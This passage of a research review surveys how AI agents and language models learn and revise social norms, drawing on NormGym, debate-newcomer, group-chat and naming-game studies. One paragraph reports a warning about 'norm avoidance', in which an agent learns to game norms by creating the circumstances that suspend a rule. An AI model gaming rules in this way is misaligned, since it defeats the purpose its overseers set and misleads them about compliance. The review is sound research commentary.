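
O′ = [(1 − H)O + H] / [HO + (1 − H)].

The norm may have lapsed or returned since the last observation, so the agent first adjusts its odds to O′ to allow for such a change, then doubles or halves O′ as before. If H, the probability of a change between observations, is 0, the odds stay the same between observations and can grow without limit. Otherwise, O′ cannot exceed (1 − H)/H, however much evidence the agent has seen. When H is 1%, this limit is 99 to 1.

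After 100 observations that support a norm, an agent that assumes a 1% chance of change puts the odds that the norm holds at about 99 to 1. Six contrary observations in a row then lower the odds to 24.8, 9.9, 4.5, 2.2, 1.06 and 0.53 to 1. The odds are almost even after the fifth, and after the sixth the agent believes the norm probably does not hold.

This speed also causes false alarms. If a typical observation favours one side by 2 to 1, a third of observations will favour the wrong side even while the norm is in force. The table compares three agents.

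| Assumed chance of change per step | Odds after 100 supporting observations | Contrary observations needed to lose the belief | Chance of such a run while the norm holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 | 100 to reach even odds | Practically nil |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 6 | 1 in 729 |
| 10% | 9.2 to 1 | 2 | 1 in 9 |

A run of six misleading observations occurs about once every 1,100 observations, and a run of two about once every 12. Mixed sequences can also change the agent's belief, so false alarms are more common than these figures. An agent that allowed for a 10% chance of change would keep dropping norms that everyone else still enforced. Glaze and his colleagues point out that stronger evidence eases the trade-off. A clear reprimand from several people could show in one observation whether a norm has changed.

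People seem to allow for change in simple perceptual tasks. Glaze and his colleagues asked people to judge which of two triangles had produced a star. The source switched between the triangles at an undisclosed rate, and participants adjusted to different rates, though imperfectly. In a similar task, *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* reports that 76.7% of participants did better than a rule that weighs all past evidence equally. Neither result shows that people estimate how often norms change, which is much harder to learn because most norms change rarely.

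Oldenburg and Tan's update corresponds to the first row of the table, and their learner revises even more slowly than the example suggests. On the immediate payoffs worked out earlier, a detour around a neighbour's apple favours the rule by 1.86 to 1, but taking the apple counts against it by only 1.46 to 1. A newcomer that started with a 5% belief in the rule and saw 100 detours would have to see about 156 apples taken before its belief fell back to 50%. The experienced agents in that simulation could not revise their beliefs at all, because Oldenburg and Tan gave them a belief of exactly 1 in each norm, and Bayes' rule cannot lower a belief of 1.

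### Noticing that others have changed

An alternative is to watch for the moment of change. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* does this with a monitor outside the agents that looks for signs of a harmful new norm. The monitor tracks a number Z, such as the inequality of the agents' rewards, and keeps a running total

S ← max(0, S + Z − μ − δ),

where μ is the normal level of Z and δ is a margin for small fluctuations. It raises an alarm when S crosses a threshold, then starts again from zero. Suppose that inequality is normally 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.48. If inequality rises to 0.30 and stays there, S grows by 0.05 per step, and the alarm sounds at the tenth. One odd reading of 0.40 adds 0.15, which drains away over the next few steps. The monitor keeps adjusting the threshold to hold the long-run rate of false alarms at a chosen level. Its alarm means that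 behaviour has shifted, and leaves open what the new norm is.

Restarting the learner is a cruder way to discard outdated evidence. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that restarts in response to possible changes, without knowing in advance how often its opponent will switch policies. An opponent that switches only once is intuitively easy to deal with, but a measure of how much its policy varies over the whole run can still be very high. The algorithm therefore also adapts to the number of switches. A revised norm resembles this kind of opponent because it involves one lasting change, with stable behaviour before and after.

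Shukla and colleagues tested a learner that learns at two speeds. It describes other players with a few prototypes, each giving a probability for every action. After each observation, it updates its belief about which prototype fits the current player. It never lets its belief in any prototype fall to zero, so old evidence cannot rule one out for good. After every two observations, it also adjusts the prototypes themselves.

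In one experiment, the opponents changed their behaviour once, at step 100, and the researchers measured how much payoff the learner missed over the next 100 rounds compared with the best response to the new behaviour. They tested 36 conditions based on 12 small games, with changes that shifted 10%, 30% or 70% of the probability from some actions to others. The best response changed in 5, 10 and 26 of the conditions, respectively. The new learner's advantage over three other methods was clearest after the large changes. After the medium changes, Online EM, which also learns prototypes as it goes, missed the least payoff.

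Longer runs had a switch every 200 rounds and a 1% chance of one in any other round. Over 1,000 rounds, the new learner missed 163.0 points in the periods after switches, compared with 187.1 for Online EM and 207.8 for a method that expects switches but never changes its prototypes. That last method predicted the opponents' actions best after a switch but missed the most points, so in practice, too, a learner can predict well and still adapt poorly.

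The opponents switched on a schedule and never punished anyone, so these learners were adapting to a change somebody else had made, which is closer to following a new rule than to making one as a group.

### Why nobody moves first

Artificial agents can face the same early-mover problem as the players in the blue and green game. Suppose that members of a large group meet in pairs, and each gains 100 if both use the same convention and loses 50 if they do not. If a share q of the group uses the new convention, an agent gains 100q − 50(1 − q) on average by using it and 100(1 − q) − 50q by using the old one. The new convention gives the higher average only if q exceeds 1/2.

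Suppose an event raises the reward for matching on the new convention to 200. An agent using it then earns an average of 200q − 50(1 − q), where q is the chance that its partner uses it too. This beats the old convention once q exceeds 37.5%. The first agent to switch still has no one to match with, so it loses 50 in every meeting where the old convention would have earned it 100. Even a reward of 1,300 would only lower the threshold to 10%.

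This example describes a convention, and punishment makes it harder to change. If users of the old convention also impose a 50-point fine on everyone they meet who uses the new one, the threshold rises from 37.5% to 44.4%.

Random exploration is unlikely to get a group of reinforcement learning agents across such a threshold. If 24 agents each try the new convention 5% of the time and receive the higher reward of 200 when they match on it, each learns that the new convention brings −37.5 points on average and the old one 92.5. The new convention earns more points in a given round only if at least 9 of the other 23 agents try it at once, which happens by chance less than once in a million rounds. Even then, one good round would barely change an agent's estimate of the new convention's value.

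People sometimes change their behaviour first in the hope that others will follow. A simple reinforcement learning agent treats the others' behaviour as part of its environment, so it has no such reason to change first. Some algorithms do account for an agent's influence on others. Shukla and colleagues mention one called LOLA, which anticipates how other agents will learn. A public signal could also help by leading many agents to switch at once, if each expects the others to respond to it.

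When a group fails to revise a norm, its agents may still have noticed that conditions changed. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents that settled on blue berries might well keep planting them even if blue became less rewarding, because an agent that switched to red on its own would risk punishment and add little to the growth of red berries.

### After training stops

Freezing a team's weights also freezes the convention the team has learned. If the convention later becomes unacceptable, developers can block it from outside or edit the weights.

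In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that had to get through a narrow passage. The robots had learned a pattern in which one yields or blocks the way while another goes through. The researchers then treated this pattern as forbidden and added a filter that intercepted any action about to complete it. The pattern's highest rate across the test conditions fell from 75.5% to 34.1%, but the robots' average reward also fell, from 47.5 to 29.6. Their networks kept proposing the old moves and the filter kept stopping them, so the robots made little progress near the passage.

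The researchers' own method, CARVE, changes the weights in four stages:

- It replaces individual agents' actions with plausible alternatives to estimate which decisions make the forbidden pattern more likely.
- It looks for changes to the weights that affect those decisions strongly and other behaviour weakly.
- It helps the agents learn another way to do the task.
- It tries to provoke the old pattern again.

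In the passage, CARVE reduced the old pattern about as much as the filter did, while the average reward rose to 158.2. The robots had therefore found a much better way through, but they still followed the old pattern in 34.0% of attempts under the worst conditions. Across five test environments, CARVE reduced this worst-case rate by 83.3% on average, with a median loss of 5.9% in task performance.

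Wu and colleagues explain that retraining a single agent would not be enough, because a convention is "not owned by one agent or one trajectory" and other agents can take over the same roles. CARVE can remove a convention from the whole team, but this is revision by the designers, who have to notice that the convention is obsolete and define it precisely.

Another approach keeps norms outside the network as written rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the example of a care robot that must call for help within four minutes if it finds someone on the floor, unless that person does not agree. People can change such a rule, and checks during use can enforce the new version. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, adds advisers that weigh arguments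 about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and trains the agent under their supervision. He also warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms. An agent might, for example, create the circumstances that suspend a rule, and an observer could mistake this for a change in the norm.

Written rules are easy to update, but things can go wrong if the trained policy stays the same, as with the robots in the passage. Lifting a ban may also have little effect, because a policy that has learned never to do something will not necessarily start doing it when a rule permits it.

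Memory and in-context learning let an agent adapt without changing its weights. Developers can prepare an agent to do this with meta-learning, which trains it on many tasks so that it learns how to adapt to new ones. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests it on others, such as Mastermind. The model plays several rounds of each game and has to improve using only the record of what has happened so far. In one training game, it must work out how an opponent tends to play and adjust its own play.

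*CooT* (2025) describes a similar method for adapting to new partners, in which a network called PACE condenses recent rounds into a summary. During training, the agent earns extra reward for actions that help identify its partner. After training, only the summary guides its behaviour. Such an agent could quickly recognise when its partners switch from one familiar way of working to another. It would also avoid forgetting and loss of plasticity during use, since its weights no longer change.

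However, memory lasts only as long as the developers keep it, and a fresh copy of the agent starts with the old norm. In-context learning also depends on what training taught the agent to look for. Li and colleagues found that further training in NormGym made language models somewhat better at following hidden norms but not much more responsive to social evidence, though they tested this only on a relatively small model. Since each episode has a single fixed norm, this training does not reward a model for reconsidering a rule it has already worked out.

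Meta-learning could address this by training the agent on episodes in which the norm sometimes changes without warning, but the developers would have to decide how often. If norms changed at one step in ten, the agent could learn to overreact as much as the one in the last row of the table. If they almost never changed, it could learn to ignore the first six people who stopped complying.

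## Can language models work out a community's unwritten rules?

In-context learning can help a language model follow norms only if the model can tell from a community's conduct what that community enforces. Hadfield and her colleagues call the ability to work this out and act on it "normative competence". *Reading the Room* (Wynn et al., October 2026) and *NormGym* (Li et al., November 2026), both of which Hadfield co-wrote, tested language models for this ability.

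### Why the rules are arbitrary

Language models are trained on many descriptions of queues, table manners and office etiquette. If one waits its turn in a simulated café, an observer can't tell whether it learned the rule there or during training.

A model may also comply with a norm because it happens to match the model's usual manner. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, put six language models into simulated group chats with hidden norms, some of which came in opposing pairs. The models complied 99.3% of the time in groups that expected informal address, but 64.3% of the time in those that expected formal address. A model that is casual with everybody would comply almost perfectly in the informal groups without learning anything.

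Both *NormGym* and *Reading the Room* therefore use silly rules, like the taboo on the harmless berry. In one community, agents may move only on even-numbered turns, and in another, they must write "drendal" instead of "and". A model could not have learned from its training text that these groups have these rules, so if it follows them reliably, it must have learned them from the group.

People joining a new workplace can often guess why a rule exists, which helps them learn it. Arbitrary rules remove this help, so the scores may understate how well a model would do in an ordinary community.

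### A newcomer in the café

The 50 norms in NormGym belong to four families:

- Access norms limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms govern how or when an agent may act, such as walking clockwise or visiting a marked area before sitting down.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag or form a staircase.
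- Allocation norms divide up shared resources. At most two agents may stand in a certain area, or agents with orange, green and blue shirts must each use a different door.

When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross that everyone can see marks it for one step. During the 200 steps of learning, at least one background agent ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. Li and colleagues tell the language model that a social norm may apply and what a red cross means, but not what the norm is. The model earns 10 points for reaching a target and another 10 for then leaving. It loses 0.1 per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

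Each model then takes six tests per norm with its belief fixed, three in the same café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. A test counts as a joint success only if the model reaches both goals without any violations. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a simple route planner that ignores the norm completes every errand but has a joint success rate of zero.

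| | Joint success in the café | Joint success in new places | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its prompt | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result for each of 25 norms | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Four smaller open-weight models managed at most 4%.

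Stating the norm eliminated about five-sixths of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, so it mostly failed because it did not know the rule. This was clearest in the café's queue tests, where it succeeded 91.7% of the time when it knew the required shape but only 20.8% when it had to work the shape out. Claude Opus 5 was much better at learning queues, succeeding 66.7% of the time, and did worst on allocation norms, at 30.3%. The results also carried over well to new places, which suggests that models that had learned a rule had not just memorised a route.

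For the human figure, Li and colleagues report the best result on each norm, not an average. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. If every attempt either passes or fails and everyone has the same chance of passing, an individual chance of 41% is enough for the best of four people to pass 88% of the time, because 1 − 0.59⁴ = 0.88. The results show that people can solve these tests, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not whether a typical person would do better than Claude Opus 5.

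### Beliefs that settle too early

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate, from 1 to 7, how well the models' written beliefs at every step matched the true rule. Human raters who checked 300 of these ratings agreed with 70% and disagreed with 14%.

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the truth. The models kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions after that, but they learned little from this evidence.

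The models also relied heavily on their own mistakes to learn norms. Their beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after they saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without receiving a red cross. Every violation in NormGym gets a cross, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the rule. The model dropped the rule only at step 96, when it received a penalty itself.

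Part of this imbalance could come from how the researchers presented the evidence. When the model broke the norm, its prompt included a note about the violation, and its written memory recorded the penalty. Other agents' penalties appeared only as a small cross in a picture for one step. The memory listed where the others had been, but not whether anyone had penalized them. The test therefore measures both how well the model learns from others and how well it spots and remembers small marks in pictures. Listing everyone's penalties in the text would separate the two abilities. Most human participants said they had learned by watching others, or equally from others' violations and their own.

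Results from group chats also suggest that strong models can learn from other people's conduct. Jacniacki and Bilski counted how many times a model had seen a norm demonstrated before first breaking it, and how often the model broke that norm afterwards. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more demonstrations were associated with fewer later violations (correlations of −0.33 and −0.24). The four open-weight models showed no such pattern. The correlations are modest, and differences in difficulty between norms could produce them without any learning from others, since a model would break an easier norm later and less often. The demonstrations were in plain text, which may be easier for the models to use than pictures.

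Li and colleagues also split the models' final beliefs into separate rules. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious, and another 29% merely repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends left, but added a prescribed exit route and several forbidden areas that the community did not require. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer also accepted more false rules than true ones, although it learned in a completely different way. Extra rules often do no harm, because an agent can usually avoid a few more cells and still finish its errand.

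The hidden norm never changes during a run in either NormGym or *Reading the Room*, so both studies test acquisition and the correction of mistaken beliefs, but not revision. The early plateau is still a bad sign for revision, because a model that makes little use of new evidence after step 50 could easily miss a change at step 100. Only a version of NormGym with changing norms could confirm this.

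### What training adds

Li and colleagues tried to teach normative competence to a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Working on each family of norms separately, they trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They used four versions of the training. In the first, the model read a record of past interaction and picked the norm from a list. In the second, it chose an action that was both allowed and efficient. In the third, it judged whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm. The fourth combined the second and third.

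The model became much better at all of these exercises, even with norms it had not seen in training. It picked the right norm 47.0% of the time, up from 16.6%, and judged 79.9% of moves correctly, up from 53.4%. Little of this carried over to the full test, where it had to learn a norm over 200 steps and then follow it. The untrained model had no joint successes. Models trained on a single exercise had joint success rates between 0% and 3.9%, and combined training raised the rate to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 café tests (three for each of 17 norms). The trained models still made little use of others' conduct and sanctions.

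These results are weak evidence against training in general. The model had only about 4 billion parameters, and each exercise scored a single answer, so none rewarded the model for steadily improving a belief as evidence came in, which is the skill it lacked.

The agents that Li and colleagues trained from scratch by reinforcement learning rarely finished an errand without a violation. Their problem was different, because they had largely learned to stand still when penalized for violations and collisions. In the café, the two network designs reached only 10.7% and 16.0% of their goals with these penalties, but could reach nearly all of them without. The agents waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing else.

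This is understandable, because an agent that cannot tell which moves the community forbids does better by staying put. It loses 10 points if it waits through a whole test of 100 steps. If it reaches both goals but breaks the norm twice, it gains 20 points and loses 40, plus more for its steps. Li and colleagues tried adding a reward for each move towards the goal, which made the agents more willing to move but did not teach them what the norm allowed. The agents then reached 39.0% and 54.7% of their goals, but joint success was still only 8.7% and 7.3%.

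### Entry to a debate

In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer has to follow a norm before others will talk to it. Three language model agents answer difficult multiple-choice exam questions and discuss them over several rounds. Two of them run on GPT-5-nano and know and follow the community's norm. The third, the newcomer, runs on Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model than those at the top of the NormGym table. It gains a lot from seeing the others' reasoning, but they reply only "No response" if its last message broke the norm.

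Wynn and colleagues wrote 48 norms for this setting. Some require a symbol, a greeting or a certain length, and others require invented words. For each norm, the newcomer goes through 50 questions. It mostly watches the others at first, then gradually takes part more.

In the simplest condition, the newcomer had only a record of the last ten debates in its prompt, including examples of correct behaviour. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, and even a version running on Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, largely failed to follow the norms.

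The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit shows a language model some past conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with them. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm, then edits the message to fit the description.
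- Contrastive compares messages from established members with messages that the group refused to answer, and looks for the difference.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what the newcomer believes the norm is, what each member seems to believe, and whether that member is teaching or enforcing it.

The modules helped considerably, but their success varied widely. Direct Edit was the most reliable, and its messages followed the norm 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B, probably because a wrong description spoils every edit based on it.

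The Theory of Mind module is the closest of the four to Bicchieri's account, because it represents what other members think the rule is. In a separate comparison using Qwen3 8B on six norms, it followed the norm 20.0% of the time, versus 2.1% for Infer + Edit. Wynn and colleagues also had it estimate how the members saw the newcomer, which added only 1.1 percentage points.

Some failures had little to do with discovering the rule. Modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61% of the time, but those that required an exact count only 17% of the time. A model may identify the rule that it must use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Other failures are harder to explain. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed a rule requiring it to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

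The comparison with the memory-only newcomer also has a weakness, because the modules supplied a hint as well as a method. Most of their instructions revealed that there was a norm or rule to find, whereas the memory-only newcomer was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others were unwilling to engage.

Language models can do much better at following a group's unwritten norm when they are told that one might exist. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) showed eight models a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm, then asked for one reply. In one condition, they added that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant to the latest message. This raised Claude Fable 5's score from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5's score hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1's fell by 10.5 points. Gemini's result calls for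 some caution because the same model judged the replies. But Claude Fable 5's gain suggests that some models can infer a norm they would not look for without a hint.

This could explain much of the memory-only newcomer's failure, but not the results in NormGym, where the models knew that a norm might apply and the best of them still failed almost half of the tests.

### Copying everything

Members of a real group have personal habits as well as shared norms. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that the group didn't enforce, such as adding a star to every message, and checked whether the newcomer copied these habits.

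The combinations of module and model that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the Theory of Mind module found that the norm was to include a lightning symbol, but its description also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two designs that take sanctions into account, Theory of Mind and Contrastive, copied somewhat less than the others.

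Copying can be reasonable when it does no harm. Adding a star has no penalty, but a newcomer that leaves out the lightning symbol loses access to the debate, so one that can't tell which symbol matters does well to include both. It then gets a proper reply every time, so it gets no evidence that the star was unnecessary.

Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and its module were told about the limit. A newcomer that understood what the group enforced would have left out the sonnet so that it had room for the symbol.

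Instead, accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, previously the most successful model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models had been imitating indiscriminately. The lower scores are only indirect evidence for this, because long, peculiar conversations could also make a small symbol harder to notice.

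Children copy pointless actions too. A child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it may tap it as well, even though the tapping does nothing. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and there is evidence that children do it because they take the action for a norm. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers consider material costs when deciding whether to copy such an action. How selective children are depends on the context, however, and they sometimes keep copying despite considerable costs if the adult presents the action as the goal.

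The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A child can see that the tapping does not open the box. In the debate, neither the lightning symbol nor the star does anything by itself, and only the group's behaviour shows which one matters. The newcomer had this information, since some members received proper replies without using a star, but using it requires comparing members, which may be harder than seeing how a box opens.

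### Why the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant habits mislead a model, and found much less of a problem. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had passed every test and gave all the background agents an extra habit, such as pausing after each move. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which both forbid a particular door. For one of these, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

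Much of the disagreement could come from what the researchers counted. In NormGym, a model that copied the pauses would still get full marks if it finished within 100 steps and obeyed the real norm. In the debate, any copied habit counted as over-imitation, even if the newcomer also followed the norm. The spurious rules in Claude Opus 5's beliefs suggest that strong models also read too much into what they see, and that measuring joint success often misses this.

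The models also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debate, and Li and colleagues tested it only on norms it had already mastered, so greater ability may be part of the explanation. But among the weaker models, those that followed the norm best also copied more habits, so a more capable model might not be more selective in the debate.

Sanctions were also much clearer in NormGym. A red cross appears immediately after the offending move, whereas "No response." applies to an entire message, any part of which could be the reason. Jacniacki and Bilski found that models in group chats apologised, backed down or changed their manner after 80.4% of direct reprimands, but after only 61.4% of sanctions delivered as mockery. People often express disapproval indirectly, so a model that does well with red crosses may do worse in an ordinary group.

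The tasks may also matter. A newcomer in the debate can add several habits to one message, and language models are good at continuing patterns in text. In the café, each pause uses a step and delays the errand. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate, or having the debaters say which message broke the rule and where, would help show which of these differences is responsible.

Developers have released more capable models since these experiments, but there appear to be no published results for them on either test. The group chat studies cover a few other recent models, including Claude Fable 5, but they test norms that real groups of friends or colleagues could plausibly have. LoSoNA reduces the role of prior habits by leaving out scenarios in which a Gemini model followed the norm without seeing any examples. But it has only 38 scenarios, and each ends after a single reply, before anyone in the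 group can react.

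## Do groups of language model agents change their norms?

In NormGym and the exam debates, the community's norm stayed the same, so only the newcomer could change. Researchers have often used the naming game to study how a whole group changes. In this game, random pairs of players earn a reward if they give something the same name. People and language models can play it under nearly identical rules, so researchers can also compare them fairly directly.

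### Agreeing on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same photograph of a face. In each round, people were paired, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Both then saw what the other had typed and moved on to another partner. They did not know how many people were playing, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

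In groups of 24 where any player could meet any other, one name spread to more than 60% of the players by round 12 and to all of them between rounds 20 and 22. A group of 96 took about as long. When each player could only meet the same four others, neighbours often agreed early on, but different names then persisted in different parts of the network. After 25 rounds, only about a third of the group used the most popular name. Players who could meet anybody more often failed to agree at first, which kept such local habits from forming.

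In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues then tried to overturn names that groups had already agreed on. They recruited 194 people for ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a committed minority of confederates, who used a different name whatever their partners did.

In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the group. Some players switched to the new name temporarily, but by the final round an average of only 6% of the players who weren't confederates were using it. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

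A quarter is enough even though, by the threshold calculation for conventions, the new name works better only when more than half of one's partners use it. This is possible because people judge by the partners they remember. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, each player picks the name that would have done best against a limited number of recent partners. With a memory of 9 to 13 encounters, the model correctly predicted 80% of the participants' choices.

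Suppose a player remembers 12 partners and switches once at least seven of them have used the new name. If confederates make up 15% of the group and nobody else has switched, a player's last 12 partners will include at least seven confederates only 0.07% of the time. If they make up 25%, this happens about 1.4% of the time, 20 times as often. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to follow. A player who remembers only five partners switches once three of them have used the new name, which happens about 10% of the time when a quarter of the group are confederates. Shorter memories should therefore make a convention easier to overturn, and the researchers also found this in their simulations.

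Centola and colleagues do not expect the figure to be 25% in every group. For example, people in the game had no attachment to the old name, whereas people in real groups are often attached to their existing conventions. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reviews the literature and gives a typical range of 20% to 30% for the threshold, which depends on structural and cognitive factors.

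### The same game with language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language model agents play the game with letters of the alphabet instead of names. A typical group had 24 copies of one model. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points it had earned. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, the same ratio of reward to penalty as for the human players.

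The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Groups of every model came to agree on one letter when they had ten to choose from. All but the oldest model, Llama 2, did so by round 15, though a round may not be the same length as in the human experiment. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

The prompt gave the agents the goal of maximising their own points and the rule that matching earned points. It described a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", as if the agent had the same partner throughout, and did not mention a group. The human players could form a view of the group, and when Centola and Baronchelli asked people in freely mixing groups which name was the most popular, everyone knew. The agents had no reason to think there was a group, so their choices can't have depended on what they thought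 its members expected.

Groups of agents also favoured particular letters. When they could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it. But when Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and all 40 groups still settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it appears only when agents interact.

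The bias comes from how the model reacts to its history. After one mismatch, an agent nearly always switches to the letter its partner used. After two mismatches in a row, an agent whose latest partner chose M chooses M next 84.8% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chooses Q only 45.1% of the time. M therefore becomes slightly more common after repeated mismatches, which makes later players more likely to meet someone who uses it. The researchers still found biased outcomes when they reworded the prompt or replaced the letters with random strings.

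The next experiment added committed minorities, agents that always used one letter. Every other agent began with a memory full of successful matches on the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to change the group's letter.

| Model | Group size | Dissenters needed to replace M | Dissenters needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
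| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to the human figure of a quarter. For Llama 2, replacing M took two thirds of the group. In all three Llama models, the letter that groups tended to choose on their own was also harder to replace.

The differences between models are less reliable than the differences between letters. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway, and they played in larger groups with a different time limit. The researchers also ran each Llama 3 test three times, compared with ten for the other models.

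### A switch without dissenters

The table shows zero for Llama 3.1 because its group changed norms without any dissenters. When Flint Ashery and colleagues filled the agents' memories with successful matches on Q, the group immediately moved to M and stayed there. Groups of the other three models kept whichever letter they started with.

The model's early choices suggest how this happened. After two successful matches on Q, a Llama 3.1 agent still chose M 1.1% of the time, while after two matches on M it chose Q only 0.1% of the time. An agent that had matched on Q and then met a partner who chose M switched to M 93.6% of the time, while one that had matched on M and then met a partner who chose Q switched to Q 84.1% of the time. These figures come from agents that remembered two interactions, whereas the agents in the test remembered five, but a similar imbalance would explain why one letter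 was stable and the other was not.

It is doubtful that the group revised a convention when it switched from Q to M. Nothing had given the agents a reason to prefer M, since a match on either letter was worth 100 points. The group had also never agreed on Q; the researchers had written that agreement into the agents' memories. Llama 3.1 groups that started with empty memories always chose M, so this group switched to the letter it would have chosen anyway.

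It would also fail the comparison between a population exposed to an event and an identical one that is not. If researchers had added three dissenters using M to one Llama 3.1 group and none to another, both groups would have ended up with M. Anyone who saw only the first group would have wrongly credited the dissenters with the change.

The switches that did require dissenters are better evidence. The Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude groups kept their letter without dissenters and changed it when there were enough of them, so the dissenters caused the change. These groups moved from one convention to another, but this shows less about social norms, because no agent objected to another's choice or had to give anything up to follow the group. The old letter also dropped out of an agent's memory after five more interactions, so no agent could weigh long experience of the convention against its latest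 partners' choices.

### Larger groups leave less to chance

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team and a fourth researcher, examined how the number of agents affects the result. The researchers limited the game to two words and recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. They could then simulate groups of thousands of agents by looking up these probabilities instead of running the model each time. Smaller simulations closely matched games the models actually played.

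The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words, many chosen because language models tend to be biased about them. When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", 62.6% of the smallest groups settled on "African". The share rose to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% as the groups got larger.

Other word pairs followed the same pattern. In a small group, a word that gets ahead early by chance can quickly take over. In a large group, these accidents mostly cancel out, and the model's biases determine the outcome. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement chooses the same word. That size ranged from two agents for one word pair in Llama 3.1 to about 10,000 for another in QwQ-32B.

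A single agent's first choice does not reliably predict which option a group will favor. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups settled on "his", while Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups settled on "her", even though individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences.

A fixed outcome from a blank start does not mean that a group could never hold on to the other word. To find out whether it could, Flint and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens in a very large group when a few agents deviate from an established word. For most combinations of model and word pair, they found one of two situations:

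- Only the favoured word is stable. A group that starts with the other word will abandon it without any outside cause, much as the Llama 3.1 group abandoned Q.
- Both words are stable. Groups that start from nothing always choose the favoured word, but a group already using the other one will keep it until something pushes enough agents away.

An event can have a lasting effect only in a group with two stable words. Anagnou and Salge's test for multiple equilibria would not detect such a group, so a researcher who wants to study revision should also start groups on the less favoured word and check whether they keep using it.

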